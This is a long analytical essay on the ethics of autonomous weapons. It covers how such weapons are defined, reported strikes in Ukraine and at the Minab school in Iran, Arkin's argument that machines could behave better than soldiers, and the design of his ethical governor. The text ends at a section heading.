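# The ethics of autonomous weapons: design, moral standards and responsibility

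## Autonomous weapons and what it means to hold them to a moral standard

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. These weapons have existed for decades, mostly for use against missiles, aircraft and radar stations. Small drones in the war in Ukraine now carry software that can pick out a vehicle or a fuel tank in a camera image, and this has made the public worry about a problem that had long worried specialists.

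Armies hold human soldiers to moral and legal standards. Soldiers must not attack civilians or enemies who surrender, and they may stand trial if they do. The ethical debate about autonomous weapons is largely about whether a machine doing part of a soldier's work can meet the same standards, and what meeting them would mean. Supporters think a well-built weapon could follow the rules more reliably than frightened or angry people do. Opponents doubt this, and many of them would object even to a weapon that made no mistakes. Governments have discussed the subject at the United Nations in Geneva for over a decade. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument, which may or may not be legally binding.

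### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition most people quote comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it "can select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. To select a target is to identify a particular object, person or group for attack, and to engage it is to attack it. A weapon that an operator watches and can stop is still autonomous if it can fire without waiting for the operator.

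The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses almost the same words and also explains how the weapons work. A person launches the weapon, its sensors take in the surroundings, and its software triggers a strike when something matches a "target profile", a generalised description of the kind of thing to hit. The profile can be crude. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* mentions heat, movement, shape and speed. So the user, unlike a rifleman, does not choose or even know exactly what the weapon will strike, when or where. The user knows only the type of target, and perhaps an area and a period of time.

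The press often gives the same label to other kinds of system. A remotely piloted drone has no crew on board, but an operator elsewhere controls it, chooses the target and fires. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected, though its software may also find candidates, track them, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target. For the Department of Defense, a "specific" group means something like one particular formation of tanks, and all tanks of a given model would be too broad.

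Even this careful wording leaves some cases unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones track down and attack them one by one, it is unclear whether the commander or the software selected those targets.

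Decision-support systems work earlier in the process. They propose or rank targets or plans, and a person makes the formal decision. The best-known examples are Lavender and The Gospel. According to press reports summarised in Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, they generate and rank targets for Israeli officers to approve. The Israeli military rejects that description and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that targeting software should itself count as an autonomous weapon once it can assign targets and order strikes without an operator, because the test in Directive 3000.09 concerns what a system does, not whether it flies. This seems right as a reading of the definition. It also means that the only difference between a decision-support system and an autonomous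 weapon can be whether a person still has to give approval.

People in the field often describe these differences in terms of a loop. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack, a human "on the loop" watches and can intervene, and a human "out of the loop" can do neither. The phrases are useful, though no treaty defines them.

### Three weapons classified

A missile that skims the sea may give a warship's crew only seconds to respond, so guns such as the American Phalanx can detect, track and fire on an incoming object by themselves once the crew has switched them to automatic. These guns are autonomous weapons under both definitions. The Department of Defense puts such systems in an "operator-supervised" category and exempts them from the senior review it requires for most other autonomous weapons, provided they defend a crewed vessel or base against sudden or massed attack and select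 only objects as targets, never people. Relatively few critics of autonomous weapons worry about such defences.

A loitering munition is harder to classify. It is a small flying weapon that circles over an area and then dives onto a target, and its name doesn't indicate whether a person or the weapon picks that target. Just Security describes several. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is autonomous because it detects enemy radar transmitters and destroys them on its own. Operators flew the early Switchblade 600, an American model, until the final dive. The Altius, from the US company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still approves each attack. The same aircraft can therefore be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on its settings and its users' orders, so any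 sensible classification has to consider how a force uses a weapon as well as what the weapon could do.

The last example is a drone that finishes its attack alone after the enemy has jammed its radio link. If the operator had already chosen the target, this is a semi-autonomous weapon, since the software only steers it to something a person chose. Morally, it is still not quite the same as a piloted strike. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres of flight take 18 seconds, and nobody can call the drone off if, in that time, a bus pulls up beside the target or the crew of the target vehicle climb out with their hands raised.

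### What is in use in late 2026

Drones of this last kind are now ordinary equipment on both sides in Ukraine. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a reporter watches a test of one that dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot steered towards a car and selected it. A red flash on the monitor showed that the software had locked on, and the pilot let go of the controls while the drone flew the rest of the way itself. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. These strikes were made with semi-autonomous weapons, and the ministry said that a human makes the decision to use the technology.

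The best-documented autonomous attack took place on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. About six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station. One missed and hit the wall of an apartment building, killing three civilians nearby: a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation that revealed the case, explains why Ukrainian investigators think no human chose the final target. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none was transmitting. They carried small Nvidia computers containing unencrypted terrain images for navigation and code that listed the kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack.

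The missing antenna doesn't prove that the drone selected its own target, because a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates needs no operator either. The code is more important because it bears on who selected the target, but the published accounts differ slightly on this point. In the Hindustan Times version, the operators chose only an area, and the drone searched there for any object of a kind it could recognise, which is plainly an autonomous attack. Meduza describes an operator who programs a flight to a specific target, such as a petrol station, after which the software picks out the propane tanks. On that account, someone could argue that a person chose the target and the software chose only the aiming point. Most of the evidence came from Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war, and the wreckage that reporters photographed came from other drones in the campaign. Even so,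 physical remains and readable code make this case much better supported than any other reported attack of its kind.

The rest are allegations of varying quality:

- In 2021 a United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes it.
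- Around mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten Ukrainian quadcopters reportedly cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked them in what their makers called "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) gives the reported toll as two Russian soldiers. The claim goes back to one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who wants Ukraine to relax its ban on such targeting and is building a largely autonomous interceptor system. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes.
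- Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia has flown a drone called the V2U since February 2025 which can find and attack targets with no operator at all.
- An adviser to Ukraine's president says in UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets* that his side detects dozens of self-targeting drones near Zaporizhzhia every day. This may be true, but an autonomous drone and a semi-autonomous one can share the same airframe, camera and computer, so observers cannot settle the point by watching them fly.

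Expert statements about autonomous weapons can look contradictory. The CSIS paper, published before the Zaporizhzhia findings, says in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and in another that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems. It is probably using two thresholds. It describes "end-to-end" autonomy as a drone receiving a goal and working out its own route, target and method of attack, which is much more than Directive 3000.09 requires for a weapon to count as autonomous.

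Outside Ukraine, there is less public information about autonomous weapons. Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, and no official denial either. The US Air Force describes the first of its new uncrewed jets, which arrived at a Nevada base in September 2026, as semi-autonomous. Chinese state television has shown a single soldier controlling more than 200 drones. According to a former defence minister, Ukraine's forces are testing systems in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Nobody has yet reported deaths from those tests.

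### Technical and moral autonomy

A Ukrainian air-defence commander said of the Zaporizhzhia attack, "Machines are making decisions to strike." This is accurate in one sense but misleading in another, because the word "autonomy" has two quite different histories.

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it can run without supervision. This technical autonomy has nothing to do with values, and it comes in degrees. A drone that can find its way across a front line where signals are jammed has much more of it than a thermostat does. Philosophers took the word from politics, where it meant a city's right to make its own laws. Immanuel Kant applied it to the will in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A person is autonomous in this moral sense when she can decide for herself which ends are worth pursuing and which principles to live by, and can hold to them against her own impulses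 or other people's commands.

Technical and moral autonomy can vary independently. The quadcopters in the alleged test at Chasiv Yar were set to destroy everything they met. If the story is true, they had almost complete technical autonomy but no moral autonomy, since people had fixed the end in advance and the drones had no means of questioning it. A conscript under close supervision has little technical autonomy but does have moral autonomy. His officers may tell him where to stand and when to fire, yet he can still see that an order is criminal and refuse to obey it. In reports, "fully autonomous" refers to technical autonomy, and a weapon can fit that description without having purposes of its own. Arguments about blame usually depend on moral autonomy, but the evidence from Ukraine is all about technical autonomy.

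### The rules that soldiers must follow

International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, is the most precise statement of what armies expect of soldiers. Four of its rules come up constantly in the debate. Their main treaty text is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the basic rules described here.

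**Distinction** means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if it contributes to military action and destroying it would bring a military advantage, which often depends on facts that a camera cannot capture. A petrol station that serves commuters is a civilian object. It may become a military objective if an armoured brigade refuels there, although its propane tanks look the same in both cases.

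**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. Suppose a rocket launcher stands beside an occupied block of flats. Destroying it may be lawful if it is about to fire on a city, but unlawful if it has broken down and can't fire. The law doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, so a commander has to judge.

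The duty to take **precautions in attack** applies before and during a strike. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and timing that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. For example, a commander who loses nothing by waiting should destroy a bridge at three in the morning rather than at rush hour.

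Finally, nobody may attack a person who is **hors de combat** (French for "out of the fight") because of surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. This protects a soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands, or one who lies unconscious from blood loss. But a wounded soldier who keeps shooting remains a lawful target, so an attacker has to judge what the soldier is doing as well as his physical condition.

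Militaries also issue rules of engagement, which are orders on when and how their forces may use force and are often stricter than the law. All of the law's demands apply to people, and ICRC guidance explicitly states that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. Autonomous weapons make this arrangement harder to apply, because the person responsible for judging distinction and proportionality must do so in advance, without knowing the attack's exact target, time or location.

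### Conduct, reasons and answerability

People who ask whether an autonomous weapon could be held to a soldier's moral standard may mean any of three things. Under a *standard of conduct*, the system must behave as the standard requires. Under a *standard of reasons*, it must act because of the considerations that make the act right. Under a *standard of answerability*, the system, or someone, must be able to answer for the act and take blame or punishment for it. A single case can meet one of these standards and fail another.

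Imagine a drone hunting infantry along a line of trenches. Its camera finds a soldier on his back with a shattered leg, barely conscious, his rifle out of reach. The drone flies on without attacking him.

The drone's conduct was what the law requires, but one correct result is weak evidence that it meets the standard of conduct, which concerns how a system behaves across the whole range of situations it is likely to face. If the software simply attacks armed, upright figures, it would also have spared a sniper lying in wait, and it would kill a wounded man whose friend was holding him on his feet. Suppose instead that the drone can tell the wounded from the merely prone as well as an experienced infantryman can. Whether anyone can build such a drone is an open question, but this one, by stipulation, meets the standard in full.

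The drone does not meet the standard of reasons. A decent soldier holds his fire because a wounded man is helpless and no longer a threat. The drone holds its fire because its makers linked the visual pattern of a wound to the output "do not attack". Had they linked it to "attack", the same software would have targeted the wounded just as accurately, and nothing in it would have counted against doing so. Soldiers are also products of their training, but a soldier can understand why the rule exists, extend it to a case that no instructor thought of, and occasionally reject bad training altogether.

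The drone also cannot answer for its actions. Suppose that the next day it mistakenly kills a man in the same condition. A court can ask a soldier why he fired, and he can justify himself, confess or go to prison. Engineers can read the drone's logs and retrain or scrap it, but none of this is punishment. Perhaps the commander who launched it or the company that built it can answer in its place. If nobody fairly can, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

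Human soldiers do not always meet all three standards either. A soldier who despises the enemy may spare the wounded man only because he fears a court martial. He acts correctly, is answerable for what he does and has broken no law, but his reasons are poor. Supporters of autonomous weapons can argue that if armies accept correct behaviour from a soldier with ugly motives, it seems odd to demand pure motives from a machine, since the wounded man survives either way. Opponents can answer that armies tolerate the soldier's motives partly because they can hold him to account, whereas a drone has a record of past performance but no good reasons for its actions, and leaves no one to blame.

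Much of the misunderstanding in this debate comes from conflating the three standards. For example, an engineer who shows that a weapon rarely attacks the wrong person has given evidence about its conduct, but a critic concerned with answerability can accept that evidence and still object.

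## Whether machines could behave better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the best-known defender of the view that machines could behave better than soldiers. He developed this view in research for the US Army. In *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, he claims that robots can outdo soldiers at some military tasks and can also be "more humane in the battlefield". He uses "autonomy" in the engineers' sense, not the philosophers', and his claim is only about the standard of conduct.

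### Arkin's argument

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gives a full version of the case, which runs roughly like this:

1. Soldiers often break the laws of war, even in armies that train them not to.
2. They do so partly out of fear, anger, a wish for revenge, and fatigue.
3. A machine need not have any of these states, and it need not fire to protect itself.
4. So a machine could comply with the law better than soldiers do.
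5. If it could, there is a moral reason to use it, because fewer civilians would be hurt.

The strongest argument that machines could behave better than soldiers is probably that they don't need to protect themselves. A soldier at a checkpoint at night may see a car coming towards him that doesn't slow down. He has a few seconds to decide whether it is carrying a bomb that will kill him or a family who misread his signal, and the risk to his own life gives him a strong incentive to fire early. A robot at the same checkpoint can wait until it has a clear view, because the worst outcome for its own side is a wrecked robot. This depends on its owners being willing to lose it. An army with ten such robots and no spares may well set them to shoot sooner.

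Arkin's point about emotion also applies to perception. People under stress tend to fit what they see to what they already expect. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew believed they were under attack and reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, while the ship's computer system showed it climbing. Arkin also expects machines to have better sensors eventually, and to combine information from many sources faster than a person can.

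The third step does not establish the fourth. A machine without bad motives will comply with the law only if it can also recognise what the law requires in a given situation, at least about as well as a soldier can. A landmine, for example, has no bad motives but cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. Arkin recognises this problem and proposed an "ethical governor", a component that checks each lethal action against coded rules, to address part of it. In an early technical report, quoted in Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, he described his steps towards such a robot as "very preliminary". He has also supported a moratorium on using these weapons until they meet his standard.

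So his thesis is conditional. Critics cannot refute it by showing that today's drones are crude, and a manufacturer that quotes him still has to show that its drone is humane.

### What troops in Iraq reported

Much of the evidence about soldiers comes from MHAT IV, a survey by the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team in Iraq. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and held focus groups. The fieldwork ran from 28 August to 3 October 2006, according to *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007). Harben (2007) explains in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* that military leaders in Iraq, who wanted to improve training, asked the team to cover ethical behaviour, which no earlier survey in the series had done.

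About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated civilians by needlessly damaging or destroying Iraqi property or needlessly hitting or kicking a non-combatant. The Sun Journal reports that about a third had insulted or cursed at civilians. Fewer than half of the Marines and only a little more than half of the soldiers would report a member of their unit for killing or wounding an innocent civilian. Human Rights First published figures showing that 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that all non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, while 17% of each group would treat all non-combatants as insurgents.

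The survey also offers evidence about the causes of mistreatment. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians as those with low levels. The same was true of soldiers who had seen a lot of combat, and of those who screened positive for a mental health problem.

This self-report survey establishes that misconduct was not confined to a few criminals. The 10% figure is more likely to be too low than too high, since people have reasons not to admit such things. But HuffPost notes that officials chose the units with the most exposure to combat, so the sample doesn't represent the army as a whole. The survey also can't give an error rate, because nobody counted how many civilians these troops met and treated properly. And troops who said they would not report a friend had not necessarily kept quiet about a killing.

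The link with anger also needs care, because angry soldiers had often been in heavy fighting, and mistreating people might itself make a person angrier. Later research on American troops in Iraq found that the frequency and intensity of combat best predicted unethical behaviour, and that post-traumatic stress was no longer a significant predictor once combat experience was taken into account. Even if anger is a cause, it can't be the only one. If half of the troops were in the angrier group and misbehaved twice as often as the rest, an overall rate of 10% would mean rates of about 13% and 7% in the two groups. Calming everyone down would then remove only a third of the misconduct. Arkin could fairly answer that a machine also lacks the calmer group's motives, whether those are contempt, boredom or a wish to impress friends.

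The survey's biggest weakness as evidence for Arkin is that it describes work that the autonomous weapons now in use don't do. Troops kick people and smash furniture during house searches and at checkpoints, whereas most of these weapons fly into a target and explode. A comparison with soldiers would need the rate at which soldiers fire unlawfully when they have someone in their sights, which MHAT IV can't provide.

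It better supports another of Arkin's suggestions, that robots working alongside soldiers could monitor their conduct and report violations. If about half of a unit would stay silent about the killing of a civilian, an independent monitor could do a lot of good. But that monitor could be a camera rather than an armed robot.

### Which soldier to compare with

What "better than soldiers" means depends on which soldiers the machine is compared with, and under what conditions. Suppose that in a thousand encounters where the law forbids an attack, the average soldier wrongly attacks 20 times, a well-trained soldier 8 times, and the machine on its own 10 times. A soldier who has the machine's sensors and software but decides for himself wrongly attacks 4 times. The machine then makes half as many wrongful attacks as the average soldier, slightly more than the well-trained one, and two and a half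 times as many as the soldier with the same equipment. Advocates on either side could therefore cite an accurate comparison that supports their position.

Arkin usually compares machines with soldiers as they actually behave, and this has some merit because those are the soldiers civilians meet. If an army is going to send tired conscripts into a town regardless, and a machine would hurt fewer people there, it seems perverse to reject the machine because a better army could have hurt even fewer.

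But armies can change how their soldiers behave, sometimes quickly. In one American unit in Iraq whose leaders taught battlefield ethics during the deployment, the share of soldiers reporting unnecessary damage to property fell from 13.6% before the training to 5.0% afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% to 59%. Some soldiers may only have learned which answers their officers wanted, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the training from other changes in those months. Still, the results suggest that the behaviour MHAT IV recorded can change. Historical work on war crimes also suggests this. Hamm's *Taming America's Warriors* traces American violations partly to lax oversight and failures of training, and Good Authority's *Australia discovered that its special forces committed war crimes in Afghanistan* argues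 that commanders can strengthen restraint through how they socialise their units and hold them to account. If a few weeks of training would prevent the same harm as the machine, the moral reason to prevent that harm is a reason to do the training.

Arkin's argument is hardest to defend when the machine is compared with a soldier who has the same equipment. Most of the advantages he lists come from sensors and software, which a person can also use. Removing the need for self-protection doesn't require autonomy either, because the pilot of a remotely operated drone may be thousands of kilometres from anyone who could shoot back. The main advantages of an autonomous weapon over a remotely piloted one are speed and the ability to keep working after the radio link is lost.

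A person using software does not always do better than either would alone. People come to rely on the software and stop checking it, and they find it hard to know when to overrule it. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, on Maven, the US military's main targeting software. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old for this technology, and today's may be far better. They also combine errors that endanger civilians, such as mistaking a bus for a tank, with errors that don't, such as missing a camouflaged tank. Even so, an analyst who deferred to that software would have identified fewer objects correctly than one who ignored it.

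The most sensible benchmark seems to be what the force could realistically do instead in the same situation. This comparison doesn't always favour the human. If jamming prevents a pilot from seeing the target, the alternative to a drone that selects which vehicle to attack may be an artillery barrage, which doesn't distinguish targets from anything else within its radius. The alternative may also be not to attack, an option that comparisons between machines and soldiers tend to leave out.

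### Pity and refusal

Arkin treats emotion mostly as a source of crimes, but his critics reply that it also prevents them. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described going out to snipe at enemy trenches and seeing a man run along the parapet, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, because the man looked like a fellow creature rather than a fascist.

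The runner was a lawful target, so a machine could have killed him while following international humanitarian law perfectly, and an efficient one would have done so. Pity sometimes makes soldiers gentler than the law requires, and a comparison that counts only violations misses this restraint. MHAT IV has the same limitation. The team asked troops whether they had hit anyone, and a survey of that kind doesn't count the times when someone wanted to but held back.

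Arkin's side can reasonably answer that an engineer can build in restraint without building in feeling. If an army wants its weapons to spare unarmed, half-dressed men, it can make that a rule, and the rule will still work the day after a friend's funeral, when a soldier may have no pity left. But somebody has to think of the case first, whereas Orwell needed no rule to spare a man who was holding up his trousers as he ran. Nobody appears to have measured whether emotion does more harm than good overall, and the answer probably varies a lot between a sniper with time to look and a patrol that has just lost two men.

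Crimes that commanders order raise a different problem, because soldiers can refuse to commit them. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, several American soldiers refused to shoot villagers. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of civilians and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. Rulers who want to massacre protesters have always needed many people willing to do it, and have sometimes failed to find them, but a force of machines would remove that obstacle.

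Supporters can reply that soldiers rarely refuse. Most of the soldiers at My Lai who received the order to kill obeyed it, and the MHAT IV answers on reporting comrades give little reason to rely on conscience. Supporters can also reply that a weapon could be built to reject every unlawful order, without needing the courage Thompson showed. This would help an army that sincerely wants to obey the law and worries about a rogue officer. It would give much less protection against a government that orders atrocities as policy, because that government controls the software and could have the restriction removed overnight, which it can't do with the consciences of thousands of soldiers.

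Arkin's case is therefore stronger for some crimes than for others. Machines would do most to prevent crimes that individual soldiers commit against orders, such as revenge killings after an ambush, but they might make it easier to carry out crimes that leaders order.

### Bad intelligence and the Minab school

Many wrongful killings happen because the people responsible believe something false about the target, not because they are enraged or cruel. On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

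The most detailed account of the cause is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as military. Walls and separate entrances separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image shows painted walls and a football pitch. At least one analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery in which the school did not appear. That is hard to reconcile with the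 2018 image, unless the officials' images were older or less clear than reported.

Other safeguards were also missing. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time to check each one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, and the one at Central Command, which carried out the strike, had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not required, and the officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

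Planners used AI through the Maven Smart System, the current version of the targeting software mentioned above. Maven, made by Palantir, is a decision-support system that combines more than 150 kinds of data. Planners entered the Minab site under its old military label, along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists that used to take staff hours took minutes. According to the officials, some personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

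Some early reports blamed the machine more directly than officials later did, while others did not blame it at all. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* corrects a widespread story that a chatbot such as Claude had played a decisive part in choosing the target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* states its sources' view in its title. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that nothing published so far establishes that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school, and that the American commander says humans kept the final decision. The officials' later account is compatible with this. People made the mistake, and software helped them make it faster and with less doubt.

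Investigators outside the Pentagon have been harsher. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, because the failure to update the database and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The mission is not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial would require. The Pentagon's own report had been nearly complete for months, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to delay it until after the elections.

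Minab is a difficult case for Arkin because his remedy would have removed none of these causes. Nobody in the officials' account fired out of fear or revenge. An autonomous weapon without these emotions would still have acted on the same false information about the building if it had started from the same database.

Supporters can reasonably reply that a better machine would have caught the error. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* says that platforms of this kind can flag old data and prompt users to fetch newer images, which would make the mistake preventable. Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it, and it has already caught some anomalies. It is not publicly known whether planners had a working check like this in February. One can also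 imagine a missile with a camera good enough to recognise a playground on its final approach and turn away.

All of these checks would probably save lives, but none of them requires a weapon that selects its own targets. The first two help human planners, and the missile would need only the ability to cancel an attack that a person had ordered. Such a missile would sometimes cancel an attack on a real barracks, and an enemy who knew how it worked might paint murals on barracks walls to prevent attacks. An army that mainly wants to avoid another Minab may find these drawbacks acceptable.

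## Building ethical rules into a weapon

A machine that feels no fear or anger still needs a way to recognise which attacks the law forbids. Between 2006 and 2009, Arkin's laboratory tried to build one in software. The US Army funded the work with a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM, which added that it was unclear when, if ever, the Pentagon would use the system. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) calls the result an artificial "conscience". The system ran only in simulation, but its design is unusually detailed, and much of the criticism of ethical software for weapons is about this system.

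### The argument for giving a weapon its own rules

One argument is that an autonomous weapon needs an explicit ethical framework, meaning a stored representation of what it must not do and a way of applying it to situations nobody described in advance. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy armoured vehicles in a district for the next hour. It finds one parked beside an ambulance, with two men climbing out of the hatch. A soldier in its place would have to make a moral judgement. Nobody can take over from the drone because the enemy has jammed the radio link, and its programmers did not foresee this situation.

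Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Iva Smit made a similar argument about machines in general in 2006. They wrote that more sophisticated systems will need "ethical subroutines" of their own. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) quote the passage with approval in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*.

The obvious alternative to building ethical rules into a drone is to give it a narrower job. A commander can confine it to a "kill box", a marked area outside which it cannot fire. The commander can also limit it to twenty minutes of operation, to one type of object, or to targets located before takeoff. Anyone who argues for built-in ethical rules has to show that these limits aren't enough.

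How often a weapon encounters situations that call for moral judgement depends on where the commander sends it. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles far from shore encounters very few, since a missile has no crew who might surrender. A drone hunting vehicles in a town encounters them constantly. Narrowing the weapon's task still requires judgement, but the commander can make it earlier, when he decides that destroying anything of the right type within a set area will be acceptable. That judgement holds only while the facts behind it remain true, so letting the weapon search an empty valley for twenty minutes is probably safe, but letting it search a town for a day is not.

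Arkin points out that a robot, like a soldier, receives its mission from someone, so a human is still in the loop at the highest level. An army could also forbid its drones to attack once they lose contact. They would then miss every target they would have hit after that, which could be most of their targets where jamming is heavy.

The claim that designers cannot foresee every case is the most persuasive part of the argument, but it supports both sides. A general rule against attacking hospitals covers hospitals the programmer has never heard of, which a list of forbidden coordinates does not. But programmers also write the general rule, and they may not have thought of a surgical team working in a school gymnasium. If unforeseen cases are the main worry, keeping the weapon out of complicated places deals with them better than any rule written beforehand.

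The argument therefore supports building some ethical limits into such a weapon if an army sends it among civilians or surrendering soldiers, but the army may have no good reason to send it there at all. An army can also both build in ethical limits and restrict where the weapon is used. In Arkin's prototype, the coded rules include the borders of the kill box, and operators have to identify the candidate targets in advance. Much of the ethical software therefore serves to narrow the weapon's task.

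### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, drew a distinction that helps to classify these designs. An implicit ethical agent, as Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, defines it, has ethical considerations built into its design. His examples include a cash machine that pays out the right amount and an aircraft system that warns pilots when they are near the ground. An explicit ethical agent has general principles, interprets them to fit different situations, and can work out a reasonable answer when they conflict. (Moor reserves a further category, the full ethical agent, for beings with consciousness and free will.)

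Moor thinks that to stop at implicit agents is "to be content with too little", and mentions drones flying near civilians as one reason. His conclusion seems too hasty for weapons. A torpedo with a mechanical lock that prevents it from arming inside a harbour is a very good implicit ethical agent, because engineers can test the lock thoroughly and no argument or unusual scene will release it. An explicit agent can handle more situations but can also go wrong in more ways.

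Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference between the two may sometimes be only a matter of degree, and that one machine can be both.

### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's main component, the ethical governor, sits between a robot's ordinary control software and its weapons. He named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes how the ordinary software proposes an action and the governor allows it, blocks it, or substitutes a permissible one. In the paper's tests, the ordinary software proposed attacking every enemy it identified.

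Each time the robot proposes an action, the governor checks it in two stages. One part of the governor turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into short statements, such as "the target is in the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". The other part compares these statements with a stored set of rules. Some rules are prohibitions, which come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Others are obligations to attack, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged", which come only from the rules of engagement.

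Call the prohibitions F1, F2 and so on up to Fn, and the obligations O1 to Om. Each is either true or false of the proposed attack. The governor permits the attack only if this whole expression is true:

(O1 or O2 or … or Om) and not (F1 or F2 or … or Fn)

The weapon can fire only if at least one obligation applies and no prohibition does. A single prohibition prevents it from firing, however many obligations apply. If nobody has written an obligation for the mission, the weapon cannot fire.

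International humanitarian law generally permits soldiers to attack any lawful target. The governor is stricter, because it also requires an instruction to attack that kind of target. Arkin and colleagues insist on this requirement because it means somebody must have written down a reason for each lethal action beforehand, which helps to settle who is responsible.

The governor applies two further checks. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty, and if it hasn't, it can manoeuvre for a better look instead of firing. The attack must also be proportionate, and the governor assesses this last.

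The governor counts as an explicit ethical agent because it stores ethical rules and reasons with them, but it is not a very sophisticated one. Moor's explicit agent can work out what to do when principles conflict, while the governor always ranks prohibitions above obligations. Arkin kept the logic simple on purpose. He told Weng, in an interview for the website Robohub, that it "doesn't have to be deep" because the rules are often so explicit. Schieman, of the US Military Academy at West Point, takes nearly the opposite view in *LAWS and the Law*. He argues that following the laws of war is much harder than it looks, because the rules differ in kind, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them takes reasoning about the whole situation. Part of this dispute is about whether rules can capture moral judgement at all.

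### Fighters at a cemetery

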